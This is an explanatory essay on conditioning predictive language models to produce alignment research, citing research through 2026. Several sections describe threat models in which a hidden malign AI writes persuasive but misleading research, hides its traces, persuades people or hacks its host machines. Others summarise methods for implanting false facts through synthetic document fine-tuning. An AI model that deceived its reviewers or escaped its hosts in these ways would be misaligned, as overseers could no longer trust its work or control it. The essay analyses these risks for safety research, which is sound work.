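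For the same reason, a user can't safely make an unlimited number of separate requests. If each run has an independent probability p of a malign author, the user should expect to meet one within about 1/p runs. When p is 1%, the chance of meeting at least one is 63% over a hundred runs and 18% over Jermyn's twenty parallel runs of five years each. To keep that chance below 5%, the user could make only five runs.

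This limit disappears if the runs are perfectly correlated. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to malign AIs existing in the worlds the user asks about, and the user doesn't know which. Then either every run has a malign author or none does. A user who gives the bad case a probability of 1% faces a 1% risk whether they do one run or a thousand. If the predictor instead assigns a probability between 0 and 1, each run is a new draw and the limit applies.

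Lucassen and Hubinger think a capable predictor would be much less uncertain than people are, so its runs would be highly correlated. But an AI that understood this could hide its traces from the internet. The predictor would then be less certain whether the AI exists, though its average probability would stay the same, and its runs would be less correlated. Hubinger and colleagues also consider taking a majority vote across similar runs, so that one malign answer would be outvoted. This fails if a single malign output can do harm by itself, for instance by hacking the computers the model runs on.

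### Ways to lower the floor

The probability *a* refers to an AI that already exists when the prediction starts. A long prediction adds the risk that someone builds one during the predicted years. Lucassen and Hubinger think predicting ten years ahead might be fine, but they expect a thousand-year prediction under weak conditions to end with a misaligned AI.

Conditioning on a world without chips reduces this added risk. But the loss of the chips is itself improbable, and by assumption a hidden AI could have arranged it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a dangerous new AI within the next ten years. Conditioning on a disruption with a probability of 1 in 100 reduces this chance to 1% but raises the probability of an AI that existed all along to 1%, for a total of about 2%. Conditioning on a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000 reduces the risk of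 a new AI to 0.1% but raises the risk of an existing one to 9%. The milder disruption is therefore much safer, and no condition on the future can reduce the total risk below *a*.

To lower a, developers can train the predictor only on old text, so that it assigns the probability that seemed right when people wrote that text. This sacrifices much of the data and all recent knowledge, and the user can ask only about the period up to the present. Hubinger and colleagues suggest assembling a dataset from what is available now, large enough to remain useful for years. Even so, a predictor that can detect its own size, or how much text it was trained on, might infer that AI later advanced far enough to produce it.

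Another possibility is to train on all available data and prompt the model with an altered past. But data up to 2022 show that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If the prompt reports one, a model trained on that data might predict the world after the war, or it might treat the report as fiction or as an AI's manipulation of the record.

Developers could also filter AI-written text out of the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict such text. But if any gets through, training no longer favors that rule. A malign AI could also persuade people to write what it wants. Filtering reliably is already difficult. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses two detectors, one of which raises fewer false alarms than the other on government and university sites but more on commercial ones.

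Finally, the user can accept that AIs will exist and condition on their being safe, for example by describing a world in which all the major laboratories use a more trustworthy way of building them. Hubinger and colleagues favor this mainly as a backstop. The user needs some idea of which methods are trustworthy. If the predictor gives a method no chance of working, conditioning on a news report of its success only raises the probability that the report reflects a mistake or manipulation.

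### When to stop asking

Hubinger and colleagues' rule is to stop once less likely conditions no longer improve the output, and the formula can be used to calculate how much this reduces the probability of an AI author. Suppose that reviewers score the output 50 when h is 1 in 10, and 70 when it is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The user should go back to 1 in 100, because moving to 1 in 1,000 increased the probability of an AI author from 1% to 9% without improving the score.

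The rule can't be used to find the floor, though. A malign author who wanted people to use its research would write something that reviewers score highly, so quality might well keep rising after the predictor has started imitating such an author. The user therefore needs a separate limit based on estimates of a, s and h, and should stop at whichever limit comes first. Hubinger and colleagues think the user could get the probabilities of future events from the model, but they expect this to be much harder for a counterfactual present, a version of today's world altered to make the condition true.

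### Who is the likely author in 2026?

The chess example now applies to parts of mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had settled whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, always have smooth solutions. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, calling it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The announcement also started a debate about how to divide the credit between people and machines.

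The problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, provide a better record because people keep count of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems on his list changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. The pace then increased, with Scientific American reporting that a page started by the mathematician Terence Tao listed about 100 more that AI tools had helped move to solved since October 2025. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) gave the same count in mid-February.

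That is about as many in four or five months as in the previous twenty, but neither figure is a count of new proofs. Some of the 111 had been solved years earlier, and most of the AI help was literature search. Semafor mentions at least two cases in which an AI constructed an original, valid proof. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* summarises Tao's caveats that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody had seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem may therefore have stood open for fifty years without anyone working on it.

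Stronger results followed in May 2026. A team at Google DeepMind reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Later that month, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

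The most informative count comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which uses a fixed set of problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that seemed especially difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. By 29 October, 17 had been solved. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came at once in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

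A well-informed predictor conditioned on a new solution to one of these problems should treat an AI as a very likely author if the solution is dated October 2026, but should predict a human author if it is dated 2022. The probability of a human author is also falling because some of the best people have stopped trying. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that there was no point any more.

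Two amateurs working on these problems, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found something that looks like conditioning. GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problem seem easier than it was. We'd expect this of a predictor, since a text about an open problem rarely contains the solution. In terms of the formula, they raised h instead of asking for something more improbable. But GPT-5.2 is a trained assistant and may do less work on a problem that seems hopeless. Their account is also anecdotal, with no controlled comparison.

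The starting probability of AI authorship has risen for ordinary text too. Visokay and colleagues examined 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by using pages from before 2022. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points in the two years before. It ranged from 11.6% on the most central websites, measured by links between sites, to 27.5% on the least central.

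These figures include pages that a person wrote and an AI revised, so they overstate how many authors are AIs. Even so, a predictor now needs little evidence to favor AI involvement. At 24%, the odds against AI involvement are about 3 to 1, so any feature a little over three times as common in AI-assisted pages as in others makes it the better guess. A label from one of the most central sites helps somewhat, because it raises the odds against AI involvement to almost 8 to 1.

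### An AI author is not always a malign one

None of these counts measures malign authorship. The systems that solve Erdős problems and write product descriptions are mostly ordinary tools that people run for their own purposes. They should make a hidden superintelligence less likely to be the author, because they are another possible source of the same text.

To see this, give each kind of author its own term. Let m be the probability that a malign AI exists and arranges the text, o the probability that an ordinary AI system writes it, and h the probability that people do so alone. If we treat the three as exclusive, then

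P(malign author | condition) = m / (m + o + h)

With m at 1 in 10,000, h at 1 in 1,000,000 and no ordinary AI systems, the probability of a malign author is 99%. If ordinary systems have one chance in 1,000 of writing the text, that probability falls to about 9%. The author is then almost certainly an AI, but most likely an ordinary one.

This protects the user only while ordinary systems could fulfil the request. If the request is far beyond them, o becomes negligible and the malign explanation is again the more likely one. Ordinary systems may also have aims that nobody intended, which a predictor imitating them would reproduce. Even a harmless AI author defeats much of the purpose of conditioning, because if the predictor writes what an existing AI system would write, the user could have run that system directly.

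For some mathematics, it hardly matters who wrote the proof. Epoch AI accepts a solution only if it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and only if it proves exactly the conjecture in question. The checking software runs in isolation, without a network connection. Hubinger and colleagues considered asking only for machine-checkable proofs but rejected the idea because we can't formally verify most of what we would want from a powerful AI. In alignment research, a reader still has to judge an argument in prose, and a malign author could have written it to persuade that reader.

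## Can a model predict text from a world that has never produced any?

The estimates of who the likely author is assumed that the predictor is accurate about what people in the requested world would write. A real language model is trained only on text from our world. Its training data includes no web pages from a world where machine learning research stopped in 2000, so it has to infer what those pages would contain from pages written in a world where the research continued.

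Critics of the method think more data of the same kind would not help. A prompt selects among the documents the model has learned to predict. If the prompt describes a safer world, the documents that fit are stories, thought experiments or forecasts that people in *our* world wrote about one. The model should therefore continue with what someone in our world imagines a researcher in the safer world would say, but the user wants what that researcher would actually say, which nobody here knows.

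Defenders can't answer the objection by pointing to the huge amount of fiction set in worlds unlike ours, even though models continue it fluently. A novelist can describe the discovery of a cure for cancer without knowing the cure, and a model trained on novels will do the same.

We can put the objection in statistical terms. Let t be a document's date and w the course that history took. Every training document is a sample from

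P(text | t, w₀)

where w₀ is the actual course of history. Dates vary across the training data, so the model can learn how writing changes with t. The course of history never varies. Two models could agree about every document from w₀ and disagree completely about some other history w₁, and their training loss would be the same. Which of the two a developer ends up with depends on how the network happens to generalise.

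The critics conclude that a user who wants w₁ itself rather than stories about it has to change the model's internal picture of the world instead of its prompt. They allow one exception, a prompt containing a computer program that simulates researchers in a safe world, followed by a request for the program's output. The correct continuation would be real research, but anyone able to write that program could run it without a language model.

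### Later years and other histories

A model can infer a context that its prompt only hints at. If the prompt gives the name of the Alignment Forum and the date 2030, the model might treat the page as the opening of a story, or as a genuine post a few years newer than any it has seen. Its training data contain forum posts from many years, so it could learn how their topics, vocabulary and results change over time and extend the trend. The critics accept this, so in principle the objection does not apply to Jermyn's request for the forum as it will stand in five years. It still applies to his year-4000 textbook, which depends on a different history, because no document shows what people would write in that history.

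Even a history that never happened can have parts that vary within our world. Some countries have banned technologies that others pursued, and some branches of mathematics have had centuries of patient work. A model that had learned how each circumstance affects writing might combine those effects to predict text from a world where the circumstances occur together. Jermyn's mildest condition, an American ban on exporting chip designs, consists almost entirely of familiar parts. The year-4000 world has few, since no society has ever spent 2% of its GDP on one theoretical problem for two thousand years. Familiar parts also help more with predicting the setting than the discoveries, so a model could describe the funding disputes correctly and still be unable to predict what the researchers found.

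Improbability is a poor measure of how unfamiliar a world is. If each day's weather is a coin toss, a 30-day month that starts with rain and then alternates daily between sunshine and rain has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance, or about one in a billion. Yet the newspapers of that month would look like any others. A model might give a worldwide ban on advanced chips a much higher probability, but predict much less accurately what people would write under it. A condition's probability affects whether an AI is the likelier author of the text, but the accuracy of the prediction also depends on how different the condition is from anything in the model's training data.

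Vague conditions cause a related problem. Suppose a user conditions on humanity avoiding a takeover by AI. If the model assigns this a probability of 1 in 32, many of the remaining worlds may be quite ordinary. If the probability is one in a million, they will include many bizarre ones, such as worlds with nuclear wars or asteroid strikes. An asteroid that ended civilisation would prevent an AI takeover, but it would also end research on the Alignment Forum. To exclude such cases, the user would have to describe the wanted world in much more detail, and the model could misread any of the added details.

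One way to avoid these problems is to stay in the present. The user has the model predict one day's work by a living researcher, then predict the same day again with the notes from the first prediction available, and so on. The date in the outside world hardly moves, and the user can occasionally give the real researcher the same notes and compare the results. Thousands of such copies could also work in parallel. But as the notes accumulate, the situation gradually becomes as unfamiliar as a distant year, because no researcher has ever found a thousand days of their own work that they can't remember doing. Each day also builds on the model's earlier output, which makes an AI author more likely.

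### What else could the prompt be?

Even a model that could predict the requested world may not interpret the prompt as referring to it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a page called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)". That title would suit an April Fools' joke on a forum just as well as a serious request.

Treutlein observed that a page dated in the future could have been written today. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model would then predict a counterfactual present instead of the future. A model that has seen no documents from after its training data ends might give a higher probability to someone writing the page now than to a page from 2050 getting into the data. However, it has seen documents from a wide range of dates, and it can't be certain when collection stopped. Developers also sometimes train a model on text up to 2021 and later on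 text from 2022. If the model still learns that its data have a strict end date, it may not be possible to make it predict text from after that date.

The evidence from 2023 is weak but suggests that models predict a counterfactual present. Hubinger and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present, even when they told it to write from a future date. They also gave text-davinci-002 excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether each was authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing else in the article indicated when it was written.

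The pattern was erratic, however. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted articles with obvious errors, such as reports of Democratic gains in the midterm elections in years without midterms, and of snow in New York in July. A model that misses such errors is a poor judge of authenticity in general, so its rejection of articles with future dates may not mean much. Hubinger and colleagues only weakly believed that the model treated text about the future as fiction, and they gave no figures. They had planned to illustrate their paper with a prompt that added a future date, but removed it when further tests left them unsure that the date had any real effect.

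Neither reading is clearly better for the user. A counterfactual present leaves out the powerful AIs that a real future may contain. But it limits the user to work that somebody could plausibly do now, even if the model is capable of more. Outstanding work is also so unlikely in the present that the model may infer a strange explanation for it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest filtering out training data that makes the condition implausible. This works only if the model doesn't learn to predict the filter.

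A further complication is that people may act on a real forecast. If a model predicts that the forum of 2030 will contain a certain theory, and researchers read the prediction and develop the theory, the forecast comes true partly because the model made it. Several different forecasts could each come true this way, and accuracy alone doesn't favor the one with the best theory. The problem disappears if the user asks about a present in which nobody has seen the output.

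A model today could also take the prompt for one that someone wrote to test language models, a possibility that hardly mattered in early 2023. The web now contains many such prompts, often with the models' answers underneath. An elaborate description of an ideal research world followed by a bare heading looks very much like one of them, and a predictor that treats it as one should continue with a typical chatbot's answer. Jermyn's year-4000 description has been online since 2022, so a model could also recognise it and continue with the rest of his post.

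One easy check is to describe the same world in different words. If two descriptions that a person would consider equivalent lead to completely different research, the model is responding to the wording, and the user has no reason to trust either result. The user would learn less from agreement, since the model might treat both descriptions as fiction.

### Dates, sources and corroboration

Hubinger and colleagues think developers could probably train a model to predict the future even if models don't do so by default. Developers could present the training data in order of date, so that each new document is later than the ones before it. Predicting text from the near future would then be the same task the model was trained on throughout.

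Forecasting far ahead is difficult because a model gets little practice at it. In a continuous stream of documents, each is only slightly newer than the last, so the model practises forecasting minutes or hours ahead. Developers could leave gaps in the stream to train longer forecasts, but thirty years of web text contain only six separate five-year intervals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest repeating a reliable short forecast many times instead, but later forecasts would then build on any error in an earlier one.

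Their second remedy is honest labels for date and web address, which the user can later set to a future year and a trusted site. The labels seem at least as valuable for checking whether the condition has worked. Since they can appear anywhere in a text, the user can give the model a page, then start a label and let the model fill in the most likely date and address. If the model assigns a page supposedly from 2035 to a fiction site in 2026, the condition has failed.

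A 2035 label is still unlike anything in the model's training data, because every true label predates the end of that data. The model may have learned that dates continue, or it may treat an impossible date as a mistake. Labels also record only when and where a page appeared, so the training data has no true label for "a world that banned advanced chips". Labels therefore help with later years but not with other histories.

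Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing more observations to make it less likely that the textbook is a joke or fiction. The textbook could be online on several days, none of them 1 April. Other researchers could publish detailed analyses of it, reliable newspapers could report on it, and alignment researchers could cryptographically sign statements that the solution is valid. If three such details were independent and each was ten times as common with a real textbook as with a joke, together they would raise the odds of a real one a thousandfold.

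But a careful novelist or tester would add the same details. They are strong evidence that the prompt isn't a quick joke, and much weaker evidence that it isn't an elaborate invention, which it is. Nobody can forge the signatures without the researchers' private keys, so to provide real ones the researchers would have to sign a statement that is false in our world. A model that knew they were willing to do that would have less reason to believe them.

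### Implanting false facts

Further training might alter a model's picture of the world if a prompt can't. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making a model accept false facts, using 24 of them grouped by how badly each conflicts with what the model has learned.

| Kind of fact | Example | Conflict with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
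| Event before the data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Contradicts reports of the event |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Apparent on inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background and consequences. They did this partly because a fact alone leaves too much about the world unspecified. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, a year on Earth might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same.

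They then tried three methods on Llama 3.3 70B, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. In the first, another model wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and they kept the most effective. The second directly edited the parts of the network that store a particular association. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

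Some tests checked whether the model used the fact when the task didn't mention it. For example, a model taught that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, or estimate the cost of maintaining its equipment. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well here, while direct changes to the network did badly. In practical tasks, the two successful methods had trouble only with the egregious facts. A prompt alone can therefore make a model apply a false premise in text several logical steps away, which is encouraging for conditioning.

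In the other tests, Slocum and colleagues pressed the model to give up the false fact. They told it that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that agreed with the false fact, or had a second model argue against it over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave up the fact, and their internal activity had already distinguished it from things they had learned normally. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. The egregious facts were again the exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems and adjusted its estimate of how easy it is to find planets around other stars, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

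The pressure tests matter for this method because researchers check assumptions, look for contradictions and argue with one another. A model prompted to predict a long stretch of research from an altered world might reason its way back to the facts of our world before it finishes. Nobody has tested this directly, and a base model might behave differently from one trained to follow instructions and correct errors.

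*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the flexibility of a prompt with the strength of training. For each of many facts, a language model wrote documents that assume the fact is true, and 200 to 500 of them passed a quality filter. The model then trained on these documents with the fact stated in a specially marked block at the start. The user can later put a new fact in this block, which is in effect a trusted channel for conditions, much like an honest source label. This worked better than prompting the original model but, unlike separate training on about 10,000 documents for a single fact, was not strong enough to withstand repeated challenges in conversation.

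These experiments only get a model to treat one false premise as true, along with the consequences that can be worked out from existing knowledge. The year-4000 world would need thousands of false premises at once. More importantly, another language model wrote the synthetic documents and had to make up the altered world. Training on them can make a model treat that made-up world as real, but it can't add what people there would have discovered. The critics' objection to the prompt therefore applies to the documents too.

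### Models that know nothing after a certain year

Nobody can check a prediction about a world that doesn't exist, but researchers can check one about a later year by training a model only on old text and treating the years since then as its future. They call these models vintage or history language models, and use them to test the easier of the two kinds of condition, a later date on the same course of history.

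In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It was the largest model of its kind that they knew of in April 2026. They took short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how surprising each one was to the model, in bits per byte of text. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

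This is roughly what we would expect if the model could predict the near future but not later events, but there are other explanations. Descriptions of later events contain names and words that didn't exist in 1930, and the model would give these a low probability even if it had predicted the events themselves. Some later knowledge also leaked into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. An earlier version of talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks could make the 1930s and 1940s look more predictable than they were.

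When asked about 2026, talkie describes a world that resembles 1930. According to The Decoder's article on the model, its answers include steamships, railroads and penny novels, and treat a second world war as unlikely. A later date in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee later content, though this evidence comes from the chat version of talkie, which was trained further with modern AI systems as judge and conversation partner.

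Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn to program in Python, a language first released about sixty years after their training data ends. The models saw a few example functions and had 100 attempts at each new problem. They did far worse than models with the same design trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This requires some grasp of how to undo an operation, but goes very little beyond the examples.

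Poor data account for part of the weakness. The scanning software used to transcribe old books makes many mistakes, and in controlled experiments a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. On standard tests of knowledge, removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap between talkie and a modern model of the same design. Talkie's size also limits what we can infer, because the predictor in the original proposal would be far more capable.

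The important test for research is whether such a model can make a discovery that came after the end of its training data. Levine and colleagues suggest patents for the helicopter and photocopying, and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, as possible targets. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

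A project called GPT-1900 has tried something similar in physics. Its base model learned from 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 and then from more physics texts. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a later stage of reinforcement learning that trained the model to explain observations that contradict the physics of its time, such as the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and the card recommends a later version as better.

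Even a high score would be weak evidence that prediction alone can reach new physics. The model receives the puzzling observations, so somebody has already selected the few facts that matter out of everything known in 1900. The people who designed the rewards also knew which theories turned out to be right. Einstein had neither advantage. The project can test whether a model trained without modern text can follow such an argument once someone has pointed it in the right direction. That is worth knowing, but following the argument is easier than finding the direction.

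Other vintage models would allow better tests. *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a model of about 7 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913, with extensive measures to keep out later text. A summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, describes Ranke-4B, a family of models from the University of Zurich with training data that end in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. One could have the 1913 model write newspaper articles dated 1929, then measure the probability the 1929 model assigns to them. Repeating this for longer and shorter gaps would show how quickly a forecast diverges from what people went on to write.

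### Forecasting next year's papers

Predicting research papers published after the model's training data ended is much closer to the original proposal. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this built from about 98,000 AI papers. In the main task, a model receives the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that most influenced a real paper, and writes that paper's title and abstract. The test papers date from October 2024 to September 2025.

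Another language model then rates the prediction's similarity to the real abstract from 1 to 10. Its ratings agree with those of experts nearly as well as the experts agree with one another. The table gives the average ratings for several models and, for comparison, for texts that involve no prediction.

| Text compared with the real abstract | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Random paper from the same broad category | 1.27 |
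| OLMo 3 7B, fine-tuned for the task | 4.03 |
| Random paper among the influences | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| GPT-5 with tools to search the earlier literature | 5.86 |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

The right baseline is 4.31, the score for returning one of the papers the model was shown. The best system scored 1.55 points higher, about 27% of the way from the baseline to the score for a paraphrase, if we treat the scale as evenly spaced. The small model that Ajith and colleagues fine-tuned for this task scored below the baseline. GPT-5 was the judge and might favor its own style, but other judges ranked the models similarly.

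Individual forecasts can be much better than the average. In September 2025, a group published a paper on detecting unanswerable questions from a direction in a language model's internal activity. The GPT-5 system, given only literature up to the end of September 2024, proposed finding "answerability directions" in a model and using them to make the model abstain. The proposal scored 9 out of 10. Such examples suggest that a model can anticipate a good next step up to a year ahead, at least when it has the relevant earlier papers.

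Those papers are a large hint, since the choice of which results to combine is often half of the idea. Ajith and colleagues gave systems only the authors' names and the earlier literature, and asked which papers would influence the team's next one. If a paper had three main influences, for example, they checked how many of a system's top three choices were correct. On average, the best systems got only 6 or 7% right.

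The predicted abstract about answerability also claims causal evidence that the technique works, but nobody had run the experiment. The system described a result that such a paper would probably report, and readers can't tell from a fluent abstract whether the real result would be different. A predicted mathematics paper can include the whole proof, but a predicted experimental paper lacks the actual results, which can only come from running the experiment.

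Ajith and colleagues also ran a simulation similar to Jermyn's forecast of a research forum. Starting from the literature as it stood on 1 October 2024, they generated a year of papers day by day. Other programs chose the teams and their influences, GPT-5 wrote the titles and abstracts, and each new paper joined the literature that later papers could build on. They repeated the simulation six times.

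The synthetic papers were less varied than the real ones from the same months. They also became less novel over the year when compared with everything published so far, including the synthetic papers. Most of this decline disappeared when they were compared only with literature from before the year began. This means the synthetic papers stayed distant from the old literature but grew more like earlier synthetic ones. The choice of teams and influences did not cause this, since both were more varied than in reality.

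GPT-5 is an assistant with a great deal of training beyond prediction, and a perfect predictor sampled at random would produce papers as varied as the real ones. The repetition is therefore a weakness of current systems, not an unavoidable result of forecasting. But the repetition appeared within twelve months, in a field with tens of thousands of recent papers to learn from, whereas Jermyn's forum would have to keep producing new ideas for five years.

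## Can a predictor write better than the best author it learned from?

AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues against the common view that a language model can't write better than the best author it learned from. The reasoning behind that view is that training rewards the model for matching human text, which doesn't seem to require abilities that no human author has. This reasoning would apply even to a predictor that could forecast other worlds accurately, because it too would have learned everything it knows from people's writing. The post's author was also confused about this point for a long time.

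The proposal to condition language models works only if this conclusion is wrong. The max-human limit includes anything an ideal team could do in five years, and almost no documents in the training data come from such a team.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In the best-known reply, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) compares the work of writing a text with the work of predicting it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "3,599 = 59 × 61". Whoever made the list chose two primes and multiplied them. A model reads from left to right, so it sees 3,599 first and has to find the factors. With primes hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it.

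Scientists who write a paper's results section have already run the experiment and only need to report what happened. A model that predicts the section has to work out the result without running anything. News reports pose the same problem, since reporters describe events they didn't have to foresee. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* adds that people often take hours or days to write a text, while the model has a fixed number of layers in which to predict each token.

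Training continues to reward a model for improving at tasks such as factoring after it passes human level. A model that gives the right prime factor a probability of 1% has a loss of about 6.6 bits at that point in the text. If it learned to factor the number, that loss would fall almost to zero, even if no person could factor it.

In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader accepted this but objected to the post's stronger claim that the model's task is harder than being a human. The reader called the comparison a type error, because human brains also predict sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the claim that imitation can't produce superhuman abilities.

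Another commenter saw no reason to think that a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, could ever predict that well. This objection is more serious for conditioning. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers, so his examples show that a predictor need not be limited to the skill of the best author it learned from, but not how capable any real model will become. A later reviewer thought the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, since developers now train models on much more than human text. It still matters for conditioning, which requires a model that only predicts.

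### Ability that does not show in the output

Yudkowsky also imagines an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess which mistakes they will make. When she plays that person, she makes those mistakes, although she may be much less prone to error herself. Similarly, if one in ten of the proofs in a good predictor's training data contains an error, about one in ten of the proofs it writes should contain one too, even if it could have found every error.

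A language model shows an ability it needs for prediction only when the text it is predicting would contain what that ability produces. A model that had learned to factor numbers would show this when completing a list of products and their prime factors. One that could foresee the outcomes of experiments would write accurate results sections. But a model that could spot the flaw in an argument most researchers accept would usually repeat the flaw when writing the argument.

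Chess provides direct evidence that a network can represent something its output does not reflect. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a model that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating, including their mistakes. They collected more than a million positions in which the model blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They then trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece.

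The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating, typically varying by about half a percentage point. When Maia-2 played as a weak player who overlooks a threat, its internal activity still encoded the threat.

To test whether the network could use this information, Jiao and colleagues retrained only its last layer, which turns the internal activity into a choice of move. In the lowest band of ratings, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on internal activity from the highest rating. They also amplified the internal features associated with a concept, without retraining Maia-2. This raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

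None of this is evidence that Maia-2 can play better than the players it learned from. Jiao and colleagues selected positions in which the model already finds the best move at its highest rating setting, and used those moves as the targets for retraining. They trained a separate last layer for each of 71 concepts, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions that depended on other concepts. They don't claim that language models work the same way.

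A related experiment suggests that the rating also affects how the network arrives at a move. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examined Maia-3, a later model with eight layers. Litman disabled parts of each layer in turn and measured how much the score of a given move changed. As he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the parts that mattered increased for every type of move he measured. For forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, it increased by 0.52 to 0.88 of a layer.

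Conditioning on a stronger player might bring out some of this unused ability. A user can also keep the same condition and change how the model selects from its predictions.

### Taking the most common answer

A setting called temperature determines how the program uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. At temperature τ, it chooses output y with probability

P_τ(y) = P(y)^(1/τ) / Σ P(y′)^(1/τ), summed over all outputs y′

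At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's own prediction. Lower temperatures make likely outputs more likely, and when the temperature is close to zero, the program almost always picks the most probable one.

Suppose a model has learned from chess players who find the best move in a certain position 40% of the time. In one case, they play each of six bad moves 10% of the time. In the other, they all play the same bad move the remaining 60% of the time. The table shows how often the model would play the best move.

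| Temperature | Errors spread over six moves | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at low temperature works like a plurality vote among the players the model learned from, in which the move with the most votes wins even without a majority. The vote removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but when the players share a mistake, it selects that mistake over the right move.

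Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this idea into a theory. They say that a model transcends its sources if its average score is higher than that of the best expert who produced its training data. They first prove that this can't happen at a temperature of 1 if every expert is equally likely to have answered every question. A perfect predictor then reproduces the average of the k experts, so its score R is also their average:

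R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k ≤ the highest of R₁, …, R_k

Lowering the temperature makes transcendence possible exactly when always choosing the most probable answer would beat the best expert. A single expert who knows the right answers but makes random slips is enough. A group can also be enough, even when every member is usually wrong. Suppose one expert gives the right answer 45% of the time and otherwise makes mistake A, while another gives it 45% of the time and otherwise makes mistake B. In their combined data, the right answer appears 45% of the time and each mistake only 27.5%, so the most probable answer is the right one.

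### Chess models that beat their teachers

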